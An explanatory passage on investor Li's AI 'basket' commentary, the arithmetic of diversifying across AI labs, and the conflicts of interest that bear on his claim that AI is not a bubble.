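The "global AGI portfolio" of August 2025 was commentary, as F4 Fund treats it, not a list of Shixiang's holdings. Li explained in December that it was best to hold a basket because technology was changing too fast to identify the final winner, and Li's own favourite had switched between Google and OpenAI.

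Suppose three labs look equally promising, but one will grow tenfold and the other two will fail. An investor who picks one lab has a two in three chance of losing everything. An investor who splits the money equally among all three ends up with about 3.3 times the original sum, whichever lab succeeds. The average return is the same, but splitting the money removes the risk of picking the wrong lab. It does not protect against a fall in the whole industry, which is what people worried about a bubble fear.

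Li gave new percentages for the basket in December, but they are garbled in the transcript. Judging the basket's performance would require the weights and prices at each date. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time, so most listeners could not have copied it.

Li gains when companies he favours rise in value, and harsh criticism could put off the founders and shareholders Shixiang has to win over. The counterargument is that an investor who can lose money has a strong reason to find mistakes, and that access to the labs gives him early news of changes in method. Li's 2024 forecast may have come from such access, although press reports about Strawberry would have been enough to suggest it.

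The penalty for being wrong is limited, because Shixiang invests largely for other people, who bear most of any loss. If the reported DeepSeek investment was on the usual terms, nobody can sell that stake until 2031, so a bad judgement could take years to show up in the returns.

Neither Li nor Shixiang is known to have disclosed which companies the firm held when Li discussed them. F4 Fund's four named holdings include neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, but most of the firm's reported investments remain unnamed. Li has sometimes spoken against an investor's interest, for example by warning that many people would lose their money in the AI war. Li's claim that AI is not a bubble deserves more suspicion. It suits a firm that invests in AI, and the idea of a war gives people a reason to keep spending even when they expect a poor return.
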